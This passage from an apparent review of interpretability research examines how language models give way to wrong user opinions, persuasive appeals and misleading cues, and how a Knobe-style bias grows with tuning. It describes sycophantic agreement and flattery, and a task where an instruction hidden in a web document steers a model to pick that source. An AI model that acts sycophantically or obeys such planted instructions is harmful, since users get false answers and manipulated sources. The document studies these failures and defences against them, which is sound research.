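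Pandey found better transfer from sycophancy to lying, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey suggests that ordinary probes pick up too much task-specific information. The two studies also differ in that Pandey's probes detect whether the user's statement is wrong, whereas those of Ying and colleagues detect whether the model's own answer is false. A model could encode the error in the user's statement without marking its later agreement as false.

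Genadi and colleagues found that the directions for giving way to a user had little in common with directions that earlier research had linked to truthfulness, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering the model towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often it gave way.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a model "knows" helium is right while it answers hydrogen, because the model may never use the pattern the probe finds. The model can answer correctly without the user's opinion, since the test uses only questions where it does so. It is unclear whether the model also works out helium when the opinion is present, and whether that result affects its choice.

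In ablations by Chen and colleagues, turning off an opinion head often restores the correct answer, so the rest of the network can still retrieve helium from a prompt that contains the opinion. But it may do so only because the head is off. The retrieval heads carry hydrogen when the opinion heads are on, which suggests that the model often never finishes retrieving helium in a normal run.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Pandey's findings, because the tasks differ. "Am I correct?" is a request to check a claim, and a signal that the claim is wrong would be useful for that. The model may answer a multiple-choice question without checking the user's answer. To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, researchers would need to find the error signal on questions where the model agrees with a wrong answer. They would also need to show that altering only that signal changes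 the model's agreement in the predicted direction, on new questions and in several models. The current evidence doesn't meet this standard, because the effects in Gemma and Qwen were opposite.

### Agreement and praise

The word "sycophancy" also covers flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. In one example, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5." This reply contains both sycophantic praise and agreement. If the user had correctly said 6, repeating it would be genuine agreement.

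One study used arithmetic and simple facts to vary independently whether the claim was true and whether praise was present. It computed directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise by subtracting average activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

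Steering seemed to confirm the separation. Averaged over layers, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction in Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour by 16.6 points and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. Steering praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the most affected other behaviour by 0.4. The separation was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

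These figures are weaker evidence than they appear that separate directions control sycophantic and genuine agreement. Before steering, the model accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues could only push sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction controlling all agreement could produce the same pattern. Pushing it up would make the model accept false claims, but its acceptance of true claims could hardly rise, while pushing it down would make the model reject true claims, but its acceptance of false ones could hardly fall.

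Their test on harder questions partly avoids this problem. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with a user's misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the next most affected one. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement are separable to some degree, but less cleanly than on the easy questions.

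Models may also represent agreement differently depending on the subject. Pandey found that some of the attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying also rank highly when a model agrees with a user's opinion on a matter of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. However, the heads' output in that case lies along a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors.

The evidence for separating praise from agreement is better, since both started near zero on false claims and could have risen together. However, it comes from compliments that the researchers added to short factual answers. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise from models exaggerates the quality of something the user has produced. Praise and agreement may be harder to separate in those cases, because calling a flawed argument excellent is also a kind of agreement. Still, a model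 that has stopped accepting wrong answers may continue to flatter its users, so *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) has good reason to warn against measuring sycophancy with a single score.

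## Switching answers after a persuasive passage

Unlike a bare opinion, a persuasive passage argues for the wrong answer, though often badly. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, trace the effect of such passages from the prompt to the letter the model chooses. In their account, attention heads in earlier layers pick up information from the passage and write it onto the answer options. This changes which option a few later heads attend to, and those heads copy that option's identity to the last position. They test more of these steps by intervention than most accounts of biased choices do.

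### Appeals for a wrong answer

The experiments use 489 factual questions with four options: the right answer, a wrong answer that the passages promote (the target), and two others. Each question has nine short passages, or appeals, of which three use logic, three use credibility and three use emotion. In one question, the right answer is Ferdinand Magellan and the target is Christopher Columbus. One appeal begins, "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator, this is an undisputed fact", but this is just as true of Magellan.

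Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B on matched pairs of prompts. One prompt had a persuasive appeal before the answer options, and the other had a neutral sentence in its place, with the same question and option order. On questions that a model answered correctly after the neutral sentence, the appeals made Gemma choose the target option 30% of the time and OLMo 55%, with Llama and Qwen in between.

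To look for the mechanism, they took the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly after the neutral sentence. For each model, they kept only the appeals that made it switch to the target. They also dropped cases where the model's answer to either prompt was less than 10 percentage points more probable than the next option. This left 277 of 1,179 possible cases for Llama and 142 for Gemma.

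### The decision heads

Sun and colleagues patched every attention head and MLP block, one at a time, from the neutral prompt into the persuasive one. A component's restoration score is

R = average of (p_patched − p_persuaded),

where p is the probability of the right answer. Nearly all components score close to zero. The exceptions are a few heads in the middle layers, which Sun and colleagues call decision heads. Llama's is head 24 in layer 17. In a later experiment with reworded appeals, patching this one head raised the right answer's probability by 55 points on average, about two thirds of the gap between the persuasive and neutral prompts. Gemma's decision head closed 73% of the gap, and each of Qwen's two closed about 35%.

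These heads are not specific to persuasion. Sun and colleagues also used short stories that leave a question open, so the right answer is "cannot be determined", and longer versions that add a fact settling it. They replaced each head's output on the shorter version with its output on the longer one. Llama's decision head had a larger effect than any of the other 1,023 heads and produced the answer supported by the added fact in 44.6% of 500 cases. Gemma's also ranked first, at 47.4%, and OLMo's ranked second. Qwen's two heads ranked first and third but changed the answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of cases.

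The same heads help a model change its answer for both good and bad reasons, much like the answer-retrieval heads that Chen and colleagues found. The cause of the persuasion must therefore be in the input to these heads.

### Four clusters, one for each option

Sun and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a decision head's outputs. In Llama, three directions account for about 85% of the variation. Along these directions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The residual stream shows little of this grouping just before the head. The head's output moves from the right answer's corner to the target's when an appeal succeeds, and stays where it was when the appeal fails.

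The tetrahedron itself is unsurprising, because any four clusters about equally far apart form one. In each model, 16 other heads sampled from different depths showed much weaker clusters, which is more informative. Patching only the three-dimensional part of the decision head's output also restored much of the right answer's probability, while patching the rest changed that probability by at most 2.2 points.

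Sun and colleagues interpret the move between corners as a sharp jump rather than a gradual loss of confidence. However, they had already removed the close calls, which are most likely to fall between two corners.

### Copying whatever gets attention

A head's weights are the same in both prompts, so its output can change only if it attends to different tokens or if the tokens hold different information. To check what the head does with a token it attends to, Sun and colleagues first applied its output-value matrix to the average vector for each option's tokens. The result pointed almost exactly the same way as the head's output when it selects that option, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. An earlier version of the paper lists slightly lower values for Llama, from 0.944 to 0.985, but the similarity for every mismatched pair of options is negative. The head therefore seems to copy an option's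 identity with little further processing.

They then tested whether attention alone could explain the switch. In the persuasive run, they replaced the head's attention to the answer list with its attention from the neutral run, leaving the information at each token unchanged. This raised the right answer's probability by 20 to 57 percentage points, depending on the head. On the reworded appeals, they ran a stricter version that changed only how the head divided its attention among the options, keeping the total the same. This achieved 77% to 92% of the gain from replacing the head's whole output, so most of the effect comes from how the head divides its attention among the options.

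The heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option, so they resemble the content-gatherer heads in Chinchilla more than its correct-letter heads, which attend to the letters.

### The direction that controls attention

Sun and colleagues approximated the head's query-key match between the last position and each token with one direction on each side:

attention score of token j ≈ (u_q · r_last) × c × (u_k · r_j).

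Here r_last is the vector at the last position, r_j is the vector at token j, and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on u_k · r_j. Sun and colleagues call u_k the option-routing feature. Suppose u_k · r_j is 4 at the end of Magellan's option and 2 at the end of Columbus's. If the appeal raises the 2 to 5, the head will attend more to Columbus's option and copy it instead.

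They fitted the two directions to the head's attention scores, without using the answers. On new prompts, the three tokens with the highest predicted scores overlapped with the real top three by 64% to 83%, depending on the head and task. The formula also leaves out token position, but this matters little, since removing position encoding from the real calculation left the most-attended option unchanged in at least 94% of prompts.

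To test the direction's causal effect, they removed it from the head's keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each token gets. They then added it back at the end of one option, at a strength of eight standard deviations, and repeated this for each of the four options. If the intervention had no effect, the model would choose the steered option exactly 25% of the time. The table shows the results on the factual questions.

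| Model | Decision heads | Gain from restoring attention | Steered option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 42.1 points | 55.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 56.9 points | 75.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 27.1 points | 87.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 | 19.9 and 28.2 points | 89.5% (both heads) |

Steering along random directions left the rate at about 25%, as did changing the information at the end of the option without changing the head's attention. The direction can therefore control the choice. But steering by eight standard deviations moves the feature far outside its normal range, so the test doesn't show that an appeal changes the feature enough to have the same effect.

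### The heads that read the passage

The appeal must change the vectors at the answer options. To find out how, Sun and colleagues compared each appeal with a version that replaces the target's name with a generic phrase, such as "A person was a skilled navigator", but keeps the name in the answer list. They then patched the outputs of earlier heads at the option tokens.

In each model, they selected eight heads that direct at least 10% of their attention from the options to the passage and that individually change the right answer's probability by at least one point. They patched all eight together in both directions:

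| Model | Gap closed, generic into persuasive | Gap closed, persuasive into generic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 46% | 72% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63% | 12% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 26% | 32% |

The first column shows whether the eight heads are necessary for the effect, and the second shows whether they are sufficient. In Gemma, the heads matter a great deal but are far from sufficient. In Qwen, most of the effect must depend on other parts of the model.

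Two further experiments connect the early layers to the decision heads. In the first, Sun and colleagues patched an early layer but held the decision heads' attention at its original values, which removed a substantial part of the patch's effect. In the second, they left the early layer unpatched and copied in only the attention pattern that the patch had produced, which reproduced much of the effect.

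They also compared the early heads' weights with the option-routing feature. The heads whose outputs align best with it tend to sit several layers before the decision head, in the same region where patching has the largest effects. In an earlier version of the study, the most effective band to patch in Llama was layers 8 to 12. This alignment makes it plausible that the early heads write the feature, but the comparison covers only directions. Patching just the part of their output that lies along the feature would test this more directly.

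### Why the target's name matters

Sun and colleagues describe the early heads as reading persuasive keywords, which is only partly accurate. When the heads process an option's text, about 40% of their attention goes to the passage. Of that share, 29% falls on the target's name, which makes up only 5.5% of the passage, but 53% falls on other words and the rest on punctuation.

It is also unclear why the name has such influence. The model may treat the appeal as evidence, or it may favour any option that the prompt has already mentioned. The neutral sentence cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it contains neither an argument for the target nor its name. A better control would mention Columbus just as often without recommending him.

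The selection of examples adds to the problem, because Sun and colleagues kept a generic version only if the model answered correctly after reading it. The patching experiments on early heads therefore use only cases where removing the name was enough to undo the persuasion.

In another experiment, they replaced the names in the appeals with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. The models still chose the target after 17% to 31% of these appeals, compared with 30% to 55% of the original appeals. The same decision heads had the largest effects. Some part of the network must therefore match a description to the right option, much as the opinion heads responded to a description of hydrogen.

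The proposed route also requires the appeal to come before the options, because the causal mask prevents option tokens from receiving information from later tokens. An appeal that follows the options would have to affect the choice in another way, perhaps through heads that write to the last position, as the opinion heads do.

### Choosing between web pages

Sun and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on a task based on generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will favour them. The model reads a query and four documents, then gives the letter of the best source. In the manipulated version, one document contains an added instruction to choose that document.

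The same decision heads had the largest effect in each model. Restoring their attention raised the probability of the original choice by 10 to 32 points, and steering made the models choose the selected source 61% to 72% of the time. The mechanism therefore extends to longer prompts and to a task without a factual answer. However, the manipulation is an instruction hidden in a document, so the task is better evidence of how models select options than of how they weigh arguments.

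### A small change to the keys

Finally, Sun and colleagues tried to make the decision heads less sensitive to persuasion. They left the model's own weights unchanged and added a small learned correction to the keys of these heads:

Δk = B Aᵀ x.

Here x is a token's vector, A picks out two directions in it, and B turns them into a change in the key. For the factual questions, training rewarded correct answers after an appeal, moved attention from the target to the correct option, and penalised changes to answers given without an appeal. A separate correction for the web task discouraged the model from choosing the manipulated source. The table shows results on questions not used for training.

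| Model | Right answers after an appeal | Answers kept without an appeal | Manipulated source chosen | Choices kept without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.7% → 75.1% | 95.2% | 83.7% → 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.6% → 79.9% | 95.7% | 51.6% → 22.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.8% → 90.1% | 96.4% | 47.1% → 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 52.4% → 75.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% → 19.6% | 79.1% |

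The test sets are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 75.1% runs from 65% to 85%. But the controls are strong. Training the same kind of correction on random heads changed accuracy after an appeal by less than one point, and reversing the sign of the real correction lowered accuracy to between 7% and 37%. When Sun and colleagues trained corrections on two types of appeal and tested them on the third, accuracy still rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points, so the corrections do not depend on one style of argument.

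The correction has larger side effects on the web task, where it changed 18% to 32% of the models' choices even when no document had been manipulated. OLMo's 2.0% also looks like an overcorrection. If the added instruction is unrelated to a document's quality, the manipulated document should still be the best of the four about a quarter of the time. The training penalised the model for choosing it even then.

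These tests use only misleading or unmanipulated prompts, so they don't measure how the corrected models respond to a correct passage. The decision heads also help the model respond to real evidence, so a correction that makes them less responsive to passages in general could stop the model from using true information in its prompt. Testing the corrected models on appeals for the right answer, and on questions that require new information from a passage, would show whether this happens.

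### Successful and failed appeals

Most of the patching results come from cases where the appeal made the model switch answers, which makes the average effects larger. In those cases, the right answer starts with a low probability, so a patch can raise it a lot. When an appeal fails, the model already favours the right answer, so a patch has little to restore. The gains therefore don't measure how much a decision head matters across all appeals.

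Sun and colleagues tested every head on the same cases, so the selection of cases is less likely to explain why one head stands out among a thousand. The results for the key correction also include every appeal for each test question, whether or not the appeal had worked. The correction removed 38% to 81% of the models' errors on the factual questions, which is good evidence that the decision heads matter beyond the selected cases.

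The account is less informative about why some appeals fail. When an appeal fails, the decision head's output stays at the right answer's corner, but this mostly restates the failure. The early heads may barely raise the option-routing feature on the target, or they may raise it as usual but the right option starts too far ahead. Measuring the feature for successful and failed appeals on the same question could distinguish these cases. A fuller explanation would also let researchers predict from the early layers which new appeals will work.

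It is also unclear whether the model still represents the right answer as right when an appeal succeeds. Sun and colleagues trained probes on the vectors that enter the decision heads' keys, using prompts where the model had chosen the target. On new questions, the probes distinguished the right option's tokens from the target's with 81% to 90% accuracy. The probes may be detecting which answer is right, but the appeal usually names the target and not the right answer, so they could also be detecting which option the passage mentioned.

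### Answers without a list of options

In all of these experiments the model picks a letter, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same circuit affects free-form answers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides some evidence from other misleading cues. The strongest heads it reports for those cues in Llama and OLMo are the same as the decision heads. When the models answered in their own words, patching the circuit reversed only 7.1% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 15.6% in Gemma-2-2b-it. Patching random sets of heads reversed up to 5.4% and 7.1%, respectively.

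This makes sense if decision heads work by copying an option's identity from the end of that option, since a free-form question has no options to copy. Chen and colleagues found opinion heads earlier in the network, and these did carry over to free-form trivia. The part of the mechanism that takes in a suggestion may therefore be more general than the part that selects from a list. However, the two studies used different prompts, and neither tested persuasive passages in this way.

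## Judging harmful side effects as more intentional

The Knobe effect is a bias in judging whether somebody did something intentionally, a question that often has no agreed answer. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit. He knows it will harm the environment and doesn't care. When asked, 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story about a programme that helps the environment, and 77% of them said that he did not help it intentionally. In both stories, the chairman has the same aim and says he doesn't care about the environment.

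Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. 90.5% called the harm intentional, and only 7.5% called the help intentional.

### Ratings before and after tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for this effect in base and instruction-tuned models. They used 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies but does not care how it affects them. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. They measured the effect as a gap, the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

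| Model | Base, harmful / helpful | Base gap | Tuned, harmful / helpful | Tuned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |

The gap also grew after tuning in two smaller models and one larger one. In Gemma-2-27B, it went from 0.39 to 6.07.

An earlier study found a gap of 3.15 in people, which Raimondi and colleagues treat as a rough reference. Only 22 people took part, and they rated only 20 of the 80 scenarios. They gave helpful side effects an average rating of 4.47, below the middle of the scale, while the three tuned models in the table gave them more than 6. Tuning raised these models' ratings for both kinds of side effect, but raised those for harmful ones more. The tuned models therefore tend to rate harmful side effects as intentional,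 as people do, but unlike people they also tend to rate helpful ones that way.

The scenarios come from Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*. They varied the wording slightly within each pair so that participants could not guess which outcome was coming. The pairs are therefore not perfectly matched, although most of these differences probably average out over 40 pairs. Raimondi and colleagues sampled 283 ratings per scenario from each model. This can show that a gap is not random variation between runs, but not that it would hold for new scenarios.

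### Differences between layers

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues first compared activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer l, they averaged the residual stream over the harmful scenarios and over the helpful ones, then took the absolute difference in every dimension:

δ_l = |mean over harmful scenarios − mean over helpful scenarios|.

The differences were small throughout the base models but large in the middle and later layers of the tuned models. Raimondi and colleagues infer that tuning encodes the bias in those layers.

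This evidence is weak, because any model that registers whether an outcome is good or bad will show such a difference, whether or not it is biased. The tuned models also rate the two kinds of scenario differently, and they produce the rating from the activations at the last position, so those activations have to differ before the output. The residual stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, which can make absolute differences larger in later layers.

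### Replacing the tuned model's state with the base model's

In the second analysis, Raimondi and colleagues run the base and tuned versions of a model on the same scenario. At one layer, they replace the tuned model's residual stream with the base model's, then let the remaining tuned layers run as usual. They repeat this for every layer. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. They conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers and that patching one critical layer removes it.

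However, this replaces much more than one layer, because the base model's residual stream at layer l also carries the results of all its earlier layers. The patched model is in effect a hybrid:

base layers 1 to l, followed by tuned layers l + 1 to L.

At the last layer, almost nothing of the tuned model is left, so a small gap is almost guaranteed. For the same reason, replacing the final state could not locate the source of sycophancy. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) built similar hybrids to study how models judge who wrote a text. A hybrid that came almost entirely from one model separated human from AI texts about as well as that model did.

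Patching the middle layers is more informative. For further tests, Raimondi and colleagues patched central layers where the gap was low (layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 32 in Mistral and 19 of 42 in Gemma). At least half of the tuned model's layers still run after these patches, but they do not recreate the full gap from the base model's state. The gap therefore depends on something the tuned model has normally computed by that point.

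The relevant change could still be anywhere in the first 11 layers or spread across them, so this doesn't single out layer 11. This kind of replacement also affects behaviours other than the Knobe effect. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tried it in six pairs of base and tuned models. At middle depths, it moved the tuned models towards their base versions on sycophancy, factual questions and completing everyday scenarios. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, gave tuned models the base model's stored keys and values for the prompt, which later tokens read through attention. This removed unrelated habits, such as always answering in German.

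Sharma and Trivedi explain that such a reversal could occur because the early layers contain the change that tuning made, or because the later layers cannot overcome the base model's state. To tell these apart, they also built the opposite hybrid, with tuned layers followed by base layers. In two of the models, this hybrid never reached the tuned model's rate of sycophancy, so the early tuned layers were not enough to produce it. Raimondi and colleagues did not run this reverse test.

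The patched gaps are also smaller than those of the base models (0.24 in Llama and 0.51 in Gemma), which is odd. One reason may be that each patched figure is the lowest from 32 or 42 layers. Another possible reason is that a hybrid can behave unlike either of the models it combines, as some of Laubrock's did. A model that answered 5 to every scenario would also have a gap of zero. Separate averages for harmful and helpful scenarios after patching would help to distinguish these cases.

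### Effects on other abilities

Raimondi and colleagues call the patch a "surgical intervention" because accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only about 1 percentage point on average. But the patched models' scores are often closer to the base model's than to the tuned model's. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Patched | Tuned |
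|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MMLU | 63.39% | 64.35% | 68.09% |
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 45.14% | 53.41% | 54.06% |
| Mistral | MMLU | 59.49% | 59.27% | 53.35% |
| Mistral | TruthfulQA | 42.61% | 46.11% | 55.94% |
| Gemma | MMLU | 69.04% | 69.66% | 71.93% |
| Gemma | TruthfulQA | 45.44% | 55.38% | 60.18% |

On MMLU, the patch moved the three models' scores 79% to 96% of the way back to their base models' scores. Mistral's average barely changed because a loss of 9.8 points on TruthfulQA was offset by gains on MMLU and another benchmark, where its base version had scored higher than its tuned version. Across all four benchmarks, the base and tuned scores differ by more than 2 points in seven cases, and the patched score is closer to the base model's in five of them.

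One would expect this if the patch undid much of the tuning, not only the part behind the Knobe effect. Llama is a partial exception, since it kept nearly all of its improvement on TruthfulQA. The benchmarks also don't test how well a model follows instructions or holds a conversation, so they could miss most of what the patch removes.

### Fairness or insensitivity in the base model

The patch counts as a repair only if the base model's small gap reflects even-handed judgement. The gap might instead be small because the base model hardly uses the scenario when it picks a number, or because the prompt format suits that model less well.

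The spread of the ratings points towards insensitivity. For each run, Raimondi and colleagues averaged a model's ratings over 40 scenarios. In the base models, the standard deviation of this average between runs was about 0.6. A model that picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would have a standard deviation of

√10 / √40 = 0.5.

The base models' averages therefore varied at least as much as averages of random ratings would. Some of this variation may come from the sampling temperature, a randomness setting that changed from run to run, so the variation does not prove that the ratings were random.

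Raimondi and colleagues suggest that base models learn the asymmetry from human text, but that their judgements become consistent enough to show it only after tuning. Laubrock found something similar with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true ones from false ones almost perfectly in all the models tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed that. A base model might likewise represent that Bill knew about the deaths without using this in its rating. In that case, putting its state into the tuned model would remove the ability to use such information along with the bias.

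Adding scenarios where the agent wants the outcome, and others where the outcome is a pure accident, would test this. A competent rater should rate intended outcomes high and accidents low, whether the outcome is good or bad. If the patched model still separates the two as well as the tuned model does, the patch is fairly selective. If all its ratings move towards the same number, the gap has disappeared because the ratings no longer track intention.

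A finer test would compare harm used as a means with harm that is only a side effect. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 rated harm as more intentional when it was a means. Ngo and colleagues also wrote a neutral scenario, in which the chairman knows his plan will turn a product yellow. People rated turning the product yellow as more intentional than helping the environment. Giving this scenario to a model would help show whether the gap comes from high ratings for harm, low ratings for help, or both.

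### Narrower interventions

Raimondi and colleagues call for further work on single attention heads and neurons. One way to study heads is to copy one head's output at a time, within the tuned model, from the helpful version of a scenario into the harmful one. The scenarios with intended harm would help identify heads that only write out the model's rating, since those heads should matter just as much when Bill kills someone on purpose.

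Researchers could also replace the base model's state at only some positions in the prompt. Laubrock did this at layer 16 in two models. Replacing the state on the text under judgement changed almost nothing, but replacing it on the question and answer cue after the text transferred most or all of the difference between the base and tuned models. If the same were true of the Knobe effect, tuning would mainly have changed how the model turns its interpretation of the scenario into a rating.

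Patching a few directions is even narrower, but it also needs a check for unintended changes. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used 16 directions along which the activations of a tuned model and its base version differed. Copying these directions from the tuned model into the base version recovered 91% to 94% of the tuned model's performance, so a small set of directions can carry most of what tuning added for a task. For the Knobe effect, patching a direction that separates harmful from helpful outcomes should reduce the gap in intentionality ratings more than patching random directions does, without changing the ratings of intended and accidental harm.

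Such controls are practical. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) swapped layers between a base and a tuned model with 1 billion parameters, and used controls that included the reverse swap, random activations and replacing a state with itself.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people who show the Knobe effect are making an error. According to *The Dual Process model*, a study of how mental load affects these judgements, calling the harm intentional is illogical because the agent did not intend to cause it. Ngo and colleagues found that people who reacted more negatively to a harmful outcome also rated it as more intentional. In their data, blame seemed to influence judgements of intention. This could make legal reasoning circular, since courts use intention to decide how much a person is to blame. However, *Cold Side-Effect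 Effect* reports that emotion does not explain the influence of morality on these judgements.

Knobe and others argue that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. On this view, people who call a harmful side effect intentional are using the word correctly, and a model that rated harmful and helpful side effects as equally intentional would not match how most people use the word.

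A third view is that the two stories provide different evidence about the chairman's attitude to the outcome. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that people expect others to prevent harm and promote good. Indifference to harm therefore suggests that the chairman welcomes it, while indifference to a benefit does not. When researchers changed the stories so that he welcomed the harm less and the benefit more, people judged the two actions equally intentional. When people could instead say that he brought about the outcome "knowingly", most chose that for both stories.

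How much of the gap a repair should remove depends on which view is correct. If the asymmetry is an error, the gap should be zero. If it reflects the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", a gap like people's may be right, and closing it would make the model worse. If the stories imply different attitudes, they are not a fair comparison, and some gap is reasonable. Researchers could test the third view on tuned models by matching the chairman's attitudes across the stories and adding "knowingly" as an answer option. If the gap then disappeared, the original gap would be poor evidence of a moral bias in how the models judge intention.

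## Following misleading cues before and after instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models often show biases that their base versions seem to lack, as with the Knobe effect. Post-training could create the mechanism behind such a bias, or it could strengthen one that the base model already has. It could also only reveal an existing bias, if the base model cannot answer in the format researchers use to test for the bias. How to fix the bias depends on which is true, since cleaner post-training data may do little about a mechanism formed in pretraining.

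### Biases that seem to appear with tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base and tuned versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral on three biases known from psychology. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are quadrupled, they prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. The decoy effect is a change in preference between two products when a third, clearly worse one is added.

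The researchers scored each bias as the share of target answers when the biasing feature was present minus the share when it was absent, so 0 means no bias. Mistral-7B's certainty score rose from 0.03 before tuning to 0.29 after. T5's score for belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

A score near zero can also mean that a model's answers hardly depended on the question. On the decoy questions, for example, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time. The researchers also had the tuned models write out their answers, but compared the probabilities of preset answers for the base models. When they first showed base Mistral a few unrelated choices to make the format clear, its certainty score rose to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The other base models'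 scores stayed low, so an unfamiliar format may explain only some of the differences.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, three of the same researchers later tested where the biases come from (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, using three random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models with the same instruction data should have similar biases if that data determines them, while models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining does.

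Grouping by base model fitted better than grouping by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.028 respectively. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated groups. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B tuned by other developers showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is still low, which means much of the variation follows neither grouping. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could explain part of the difference between them.

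Pretraining may determine which biases tuning will bring out, but this result doesn't mean that the base models were already biased. The base OLMo scored 0.00 for belief bias on invalid arguments, and its original tuned version scored 0.53. Neither study looked inside the models to see how pretraining might have this effect.

### Measuring cue-following

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, published in October 2026, Gupta and colleagues looked for the components behind several such biases and followed them through the stages of post-training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option. They used four main types of cue:

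- a suggested answer from the user, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a prior commitment, which is a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- a distractor fact, which is an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- a wrong few-shot example, which shows the same question earlier in the prompt with the wrong label.

Caving means answering correctly without the cue and switching to the cued option with it. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. Susceptibility also captures smaller shifts:

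susceptibility = P(cued option | cue) − P(cued option | no cue).

Suppose a cue raises the probability of hydrogen from 5% to 30%, but helium remains the most probable answer. The model has not switched to the cued answer, but its susceptibility, the increase in that answer's probability, is 0.25. Tuned models switched to the cued answer on 4% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and the cue.

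### Heads that the cues share

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a few attention heads could account for all four types of cue, which would not be possible if each type worked through its own mechanism. They patched heads in the middle layers one at a time at the last position, replacing each head's output with its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips (changed answers) each patch reversed, then patched the top eight together on other flips.

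This reversed 92% of the flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four cue types. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The 92% figure for Llama may be slightly too high, because a fifth of the test flips were also used to select the heads. The evidence from the other two models is weaker. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%. In Gemma-2-2B, a set of seven heads reversed 80%, but only on flips caused by suggested answers.

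There is good evidence that the cues share heads. The pooled result alone doesn't show this, because each of the eight heads could handle a single cue, so the researchers selected heads using three of the cue types and tested them on the fourth. These heads still reversed 81% to 98% of the flips in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B.

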